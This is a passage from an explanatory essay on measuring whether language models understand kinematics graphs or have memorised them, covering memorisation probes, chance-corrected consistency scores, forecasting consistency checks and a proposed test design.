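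To allow for ordinary differences in wording, Rupa and Andy subtracted how well probes could separate two unmemorised paraphrases. Probes still did better on memorised text by 19 to 35 percentage points in three models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. An untrained network with random settings had an advantage of 19 points, compared with 32 for the trained version. The untrained network's advantage was greatest in the first layer and vanished by the last, while the trained network's peaked in the middle, so training contributed to the effect.

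When the researchers removed the feature that the probe was reading, the probe's advantage at that point fell from 64 points to 16, but the model still recited the text almost as well. The feature can therefore indicate that a model was trained on a passage many times, even if it doesn't cause the recitation. Finding it would not show that a given answer came from memory.

The mark would be even harder to use on physics, because the rule that a thrown ball accelerates at −g appears in thousands of forms, whereas a licence has one exact wording to compare with a paraphrase. The mark would not rule out understanding either, since a model can also derive a solution it has memorised.

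Researchers would also have to agree on what counts as memorised. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2025) compares two people who memorise a German paragraph, only one of whom speaks German. Both can recite it, but the German speaker relies less on memory because they could have predicted much of the text. The paper's definition is a stricter version of the counterfactual one. A model has memorised a string only to the extent that it recalls the string better than it ever could have after training only on the other strings.

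Ghosh and colleagues applied this measure and two older ones to the same training runs. One of the older measures counts a string as memorised once the model can reproduce it well enough, and by that measure the most common of three strings was memorised first. The other two measures gave the opposite order. They also found that models memorised some strings before they had learned the language as well as they could, so signs of memorisation do not mean that a model has failed to learn the general pattern.

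For free fall, their definition depends on how well a model would answer if it had trained on the rest of mechanics but on nothing about falling objects. Researchers could train a small model this way, but doing so for a deployed model would mean removing every description of a thrown ball from its training data and retraining it.

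## How to measure consistency separately from accuracy

Researchers can rarely retrain a deployed model, so they usually have to judge it by its answers. Correct answers about the same motion always agree with each other, so a model that gets more questions right will also look more consistent, whether or not it relates one graph to another. The effect is large. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) calculates that two observers who each get 95% of questions right, with unrelated errors, will both be right or both be wrong on 90.5% of them.

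### Three scores for one set of graphs

Researchers can separate consistency from accuracy by reporting three scores. Accuracy is the share of graphs that match the physics of the situation, counted separately for position, velocity and acceleration. Fit is the share of pairs of graphs that could describe the same motion, whether or not the graphs are correct. Fit beyond chance is the fit that remains after adjusting for accuracy.

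For two sets of answers with accuracy rates p₁ and p₂, chance agreement is:

chance = p₁·p₂ + (1 − p₁)·(1 − p₂)·m

Here m is how often two wrong answers happen to match. The score for fit beyond chance is then:

(fit − chance) / (1 − chance)

A score of 0 means that the answers fit no more often than unrelated answers would, and 1 means that they always fit.

Suppose a model draws a velocity graph with the right slope for 70 of 100 motions and gives the right acceleration for 80, and two wrong answers never match by chance. If the slopes and accelerations were independent, they would match for 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of the motions. If they actually match for 75%, the model's consistency score is (0.75 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56), or about 0.43. The calculation uses the slope of the velocity graph because a graph with the wrong starting velocity can still match a correct acceleration.

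The score comes from research comparing image classifiers with people, where *Beyond accuracy* (2020) introduced it as "error consistency". It measures whether two observers are right and wrong on the same items, so two different wrong answers count as agreement. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, changed it to count wrong answers as agreement only if they are the same. They compared different models, but *What if I ask in alia lingua?* (2025) applies the score to one model's answers in different languages, which is similar to comparing its answers in different graph formats.

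The score still depends on accuracy even after allowing for chance. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) show in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that a large gap between two accuracy rates limits the maximum score, and that the score is always zero if one side makes no errors. For example, if every acceleration graph is right, a velocity graph fits it only when its slope is right, so fit can't be measured separately from accuracy on the slope. Free fall has this problem because nearly everyone knows the acceleration.

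### The 14 students again

The summary that Montecinos gives for the whole throw has 12 students with the right acceleration graph, 3 with the right position graph and 2 with the right velocity graph. If being right on one graph had nothing to do with being right on another, the expected number with only acceleration right would be:

14 × (12/14) × (11/14) × (12/14) ≈ 8.1

The same method gives an expected number for every other combination:

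| Graphs right | Students | Expected if unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration only | 9 | 8.1 |
| Position and acceleration | 1 | 2.2 |
| Velocity and acceleration | 0 | 1.3 |
| All three | 2 | 0.4 |
| None | 2 | 1.3 |
| Any other combination | 0 | 0.7 |

Nine students had only the acceleration right, which is Montecinos's main evidence that they had memorised it. But about eight would be expected in any class where one task is easy and the other two are hard. The count therefore can't show whether the students had never learned how the graphs are related, or knew the relation but found the other two graphs difficult to draw.

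The number of students who got all three graphs right is more interesting. Only three people in the class drew the correct position graph, and they included both students who drew the correct velocity graph. The chance that a random pair from the class would both be among those three is 3 in 91, or about 3%. A few students may therefore have used one graph to work out another. They may also have been better at physics in general, or have remembered the three graphs as a set.

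The sample is very small, and moving one student from one row to another would change the pattern. The summary also conflicts with Montecinos's results for the separate phases, where only one student got the acceleration wrong, at the top of the flight. If all 14 students are counted as right about the acceleration, 11 have only the acceleration right, compared with an expected 9.4, and the expected number with all three right is still 0.4.

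The table covers only whether graphs were right together. Wrong graphs can also fit each other. Based on the earlier count of contradictions, between 2 and 7 of the 14 students had graphs that fit, whether right or wrong.

### GPT-5 with text and images

*SEAM*, the test that gives models the same question in text and as an image, allows a firmer calculation because it has 3,200 questions. Tang and colleagues report that GPT-5 was right on 80.4% of the text versions and 63.2% of the image versions. Each question has four options, so if wrong answers spread evenly over the three wrong options, they match a third of the time. Chance agreement is:

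0.804 × 0.632 + (0.196 × 0.368) / 3 ≈ 0.53

GPT-5 cannot choose the same option twice when one of its answers is right and the other is wrong. Its two accuracy rates differ by 17.2 percentage points, so agreement can be at most about 0.83. The observed agreement was 0.627, roughly a third of the way from the 0.53 expected by chance to that maximum. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-5 scores about 0.20. With this many questions, sampling error is less than 2 percentage points, too small to explain the difference between 0.627 and 0.53.

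Tang and colleagues drew their chance baseline for a model that is equally accurate in both notations. At GPT-5's overall average of 76.5%, which includes the questions it saw in both notations at once, their formula gives 0.60, which would make GPT-5 seem to have almost no agreement beyond chance. Using GPT-5's separate accuracy rate for each notation avoids this. Calculating the baseline within each of the four subjects and averaging the results also gives 0.53, although the ceiling drops to 0.81.

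Even so, some of the remaining agreement may not come from linking text and images. One reason is that some wrong options are more tempting than others, so wrong answers coincide more often than they would if they were spread evenly. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses other models' answers to estimate how often two wrong answers to each question should coincide. The estimates averaged 65% on a set of very hard multiple-choice questions and 81% on MuSR, a reasoning test. If GPT-5's wrong answers on SEAM coincided 81% of the time, chance agreement would rise to 0.57.

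Differences in difficulty between questions have a similar effect. Imagine a test on which half the questions are easy, with 95% right in each notation, and half are hard, with 50% right. Average accuracy is 72.5% in both notations, and chance agreement under the formula is 55%. If a model's answers in the two notations are unrelated within each half, they will still match on 90% of the easy questions and 33% of the hard ones, or 62% overall, which gives a score of 0.15 rather than 0.

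*Do Multimodal Models Decide Consistently on Equivalent Optical Spectra?* (2026) reduces this problem by calculating chance separately for each type of task. It also reports agreement on the right answer separately from agreement on the same wrong answer. Tests of physics graphs should do both. GPT-5's score of 0.20 is therefore weak evidence that the model forms one idea of a problem and uses it in both notations.

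### Checks that need no answer key

Consistency can be measured without knowing the correct answers, which are needed to measure accuracy. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr tested their method on chess because no human can reliably judge the best chess programs' evaluations. Rotating or mirroring a board with no pawns and no castling doesn't change who is winning. The researchers gave such boards to Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any person and rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. In 0.6% of 200,000 positions, its ratings of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.25. Someone who knows only the rules of chess can tell that at least one of the ratings in each of those cases is wrong.

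The conflicts were much more common in language models' forecasts. GPT-4's probabilities for an event and its opposite should have added up to 100%, but they were off by more than 20 points on 10.9% of questions. On a more complex check, which links the probability of A given B to that of B given A, its answers were off by a similar amount in 58.8% of cases.

Some of the conflicts between answers to paraphrased questions could be random variation, so the researchers also asked identical questions four times. Randomness accounted for less than a fifth of the large conflicts. A test of graphs needs the same control, because we can't expect two answers about velocity and acceleration to be more consistent than two answers to the same velocity question.

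They also tried telling GPT-4 to think of the opposite question before answering. Large conflicts between an event and its opposite fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but those between paraphrases rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. So an instruction can improve one link without improving others. If a model corrects the slope of its velocity graph when told to, researchers still need to check whether its position graph has improved.

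### What later forecasting tests found

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) expanded the method to ten checks and measured conflicts by the profit a gambler could make from them. If a model gives each of two parties a 60% chance of winning an election, a gambler can sell it a bet on each party for 60 cents that pays $1 if that party wins. The gambler takes in $1.20 and pays out at most $1, for a profit of at least 20 cents. This kind of measure shows how large a conflict is as well as whether there is one. For graphs, the equivalent is the difference between the slope of the velocity graph and the stated acceleration, in metres per second squared.

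Models with fewer conflicts generally made better forecasts, but the strength of this relationship depended on the check. On questions from prediction websites, forecasting error had a correlation of 0.92 with violations of a rule about conditional probabilities, but 0.14 with violations of a rule about whether at least one of two events would happen. Part of the relationship exists because better models do better at both forecasting and consistency. Paleka and colleagues also note that a forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes several of the checks, just as a model that draws every object at rest would pass the slope check.

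*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) shows the gap between consistency and accuracy more clearly. Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models for the chances that a share price would move by various amounts the next day. In one case, a model gave a 40% chance of a small fall and a 38.33% chance of a small rise, but an 81.67% chance of one or the other, instead of 78.33%. The profit available from such conflicts varied about a hundredfold between models, while their forecasting errors differed by less than 10%. The models still ranked similarly on both measures, with a correlation of 0.91.

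Andrews and Sarkar put each question in a separate session. When they instead gave the model GPT-OSS-120B all 14 questions at once, the conflicts between its answers almost disappeared. A model that sees all the questions can adjust its answers to each other, so this setup doesn't measure whether it would give compatible answers to separate users. Irrelevant remarks, such as a mention that a phone battery was at 70%, made the conflicts larger, which is a reason to keep the wording of a physics test identical from one graph to the next.

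Methods for removing conflicts show even more directly why both scores are needed. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of revising forecasts from GPT-5.1. It measured error by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

| Method | Change in forecasting error | Conflicts removed |
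|---|---|---|
| Moving forecasts to the nearest consistent set | −2.8% | All |
| Asking a language model to reconcile them, with no extra training | +4.0% | All |
| A model trained to reconcile them using GPT-5.1's reasoning | −9.3% | 83–86% |

Two methods made the forecasts perfectly consistent, but only one made them more accurate, while the other made them less accurate. The most accurate method left some forecasts in conflict. When Yuan and colleagues removed GPT-5.1's written reasoning, the trained model's improvement in accuracy fell from 9.3% to 2.7%. The reasoning evidently helped the trained model decide which of two conflicting forecasts to change. Anyone correcting mismatched graphs also has to decide which one to change.

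Training a model to forecast better does not reliably improve its consistency on every check either. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) applied the checks from Paleka and colleagues before and after reinforcement learning. Four of the five reported types of conflict shrank, one of them by 75% on the gambler's measure, but conflicts between forecasts for an event and its opposite grew by 46%. Researchers testing physics understanding should therefore score the link between position and velocity separately from the link between velocity and acceleration.

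### Grading a graph by its slope and curvature

The simplest way to grade a graph automatically is to compare it with one correct drawing. MissionMotion, a teaching game described in *Enhancing Kinematics Understanding Through a Real-Time Graph-Based Motion Video Game* (2025), uses this method. Students control an object so that its motion reproduces a target graph, and the program scores how similar the two graphs are. This method suits a game with a single target, but it would penalize a correct graph that differs from the target, for instance when a question leaves a car's speed open. It also cannot give credit to wrong graphs that are consistent with each other.

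Another approach is to test whether the graph satisfies certain conditions. Zammel and colleagues describe an earlier system, function plot response, in which students construct a curve and the program checks its mathematical form directly. One exercise asks for the position of a car that accelerates forward from rest and then drives at a constant speed. Many different curves pass, because the program requires only that the slope start at zero and never become negative, and that the curve first bend upward and then become straight.

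These conditions test accuracy because they compare a graph with the question. To test fit, a program must compare the graphs with one another. The slope of the position graph must equal the velocity, and the slope of the velocity graph must equal the acceleration. The program can check both conditions without using the question.

Cutoffs need units and a scale. The exercise above requires the upward bend to exceed 0.05, to exclude small irregularities in the drawing. Zammel and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the same cutoff with images of graphs, but many of the graphs had no numbers on their axes. GPT-6 Astra gave one of these 2.5 points out of 3, reporting that the curve bent the right way but that it could not measure the size of the bend. A table of values avoids this problem and the kind of error that led GPT-5.1 to give a broken graph full marks. If the model produces plotting code instead,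 researchers can run the code and extract the values.

Rounding in tables is a smaller problem. Suppose a model gives heights every 0.1 seconds, rounded to the nearest 0.1 metres. The formula used earlier to get acceleration from three positions divides by the square of the time step, which is 0.01 s². Rounding can change the numerator by up to 0.2 metres, so the calculated acceleration could be wrong by as much as 20 m/s² even if the model made no mistake. With heights one second apart, the largest rounding error is 0.2 m/s². The grading program should therefore use widely spaced points and allow for the known rounding error.

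### A test that would separate the three views

No published study combines these methods to test physics graphs, but a suitable test would not be hard to build. It would start with motions that a model is unlikely to have seen, such as the multi-segment motions described earlier. The question can give forces, but it should not state the acceleration, because the model could copy it. For example, a 2 kg cart on a level, frictionless track passes a mark while moving forward at 4 m/s. A motor pushes it backward with 4 newtons for 2 seconds, then forward with 6 newtons for 2 seconds. Dividing force by mass gives accelerations of −2 and then 3 m/s².

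The researchers would ask for position, velocity and acceleration in three separate conversations, several times each. In every question, they would include the same description, define forward as positive, and let the model write out its working. Otherwise, the model might produce conflicting graphs because it used different positive directions or had no room to calculate. The model would answer with a table of numbers or code. A separate test could later check whether it can draw and read images.

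A program would then calculate the slopes and all three scores. Wrong answers are especially informative. If a model treats both forces as pushing the cart backward, it will give accelerations of −2 and −3 m/s² and velocities of 4, 2, 0, −3 and −6 m/s at one-second intervals. Half of the acceleration graph is wrong, but the two graphs are consistent with each other, which suggests that the same mistaken idea produced both.

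To find how often wrong graphs would fit by accident, the researchers can subtract the correct graph from each wrong one. In the example, the velocity error is zero for the first 2 seconds and then changes by −6 m/s every second, while the acceleration error over the same period is −6 m/s². Two graphs fit when the slope of the velocity error equals the acceleration error, as it does here. The researchers can then estimate m in the formula for chance by pairing the velocity errors from one motion with the acceleration errors from another that has the same timing. However, if a model made exactly the same mistake on every motion, its graphs would seem to fit only by chance, so the forces need to vary enough to produce different errors.

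Next, the researchers would change only the starting velocity. If the cart passes the mark at 6 m/s instead of 4, its velocity is 2 m/s higher throughout, its position gains an extra 2 metres each second, and its acceleration stays the same.

| Time (s) | Velocity, first version (m/s) | Velocity, second version (m/s) | Position, first version (m) | Position, second version (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
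| 0 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 5.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 18 |

This detects a model that draws every object at rest, because its velocity and position graphs will not change. It also works without an answer key, since the changes should be the same even if the model has the forces wrong.

A further version could leave out the starting velocity. The acceleration can still be worked out, but the correct answer for the velocity is that it can't be determined. The paper on optical spectra uses a similar control. It removes either information needed for the answer or information that isn't, and measures how much more often the model answers "undetermined" in the first case, so a model that always gave that answer would show no difference.

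Finally, the researchers would show the model its own three graphs in one conversation and tell it to check their slopes, without explaining what the slopes represent. For comparison, they would show it other sets of its graphs and only ask it to answer again, because some conflicts will disappear by chance on a second attempt.

The three views of inconsistency and consistency lead to different predictions:

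| Part of the test | Separate memorised pieces | Links that the model has but does not always use | Matching sets recalled from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook throw | Acceleration right, fit close to chance | Fit varies with wording and format | High fit |
| New motion | Fit close to chance | Fit above chance, with some conflicts | Fit falls close to chance |
| New starting velocity | Position and velocity stay the same or change in ways that do not match | Position and velocity usually change by the right amounts | Right changes for textbook throws, wrong ones for new motions |
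| Instruction to check slopes | Most conflicts remain | Most conflicts disappear, though the repaired graphs may be wrong | Most conflicts on new motions remain |

The last column describes a model whose consistency comes from memory. Supporters of the memory explanation need only claim that this is possible, so a model that behaved differently would not refute them. A model could also fit one column for thrown balls and another for carts. If a model's graphs fit well on new motions without any reminder, and change correctly with the starting velocity, none of the three columns describes it, and a compact rule is the most likely explanation.

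The hardest part may be finding motions of the right difficulty. GPT-6 Astra, which solved 49 of 50 research calculations with web search, would probably make no mistakes on a four-second cart ride. Its graphs would then fit because they were all correct, and fit beyond chance would be meaningless. Klein and colleagues recommend comparing against a set of answers that is right about half the time. The researchers could add segments until the model's accuracy falls to that level, but longer motions also leave more room for arithmetic slips, so the repeated questions and the instruction to check are needed.

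Human participants should take the same test to show how many conflicts to expect from someone who understands the physics. They would draw or tabulate one graph per sheet and hand it in before starting the next. People remember what they have just drawn, so the researchers should spread the sheets for one motion out among sheets for others. Each person should also answer for several motions. With only one motion, a person's two graphs could match because most of the class makes the same pair of mistakes, as in the sled and car questions.

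The test would need far more answers than a class of 14 can provide. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, the 95% confidence interval for agreement beyond chance was still about 0.2 wide with 400 trials, and GPT-5's score on SEAM is itself only about 0.2. A model can answer 400 questions in an afternoon. Twenty people would each have to work through 20 motions to produce 400 sets of graphs, and the result would still be less precise than one from 400 independent sets, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other.
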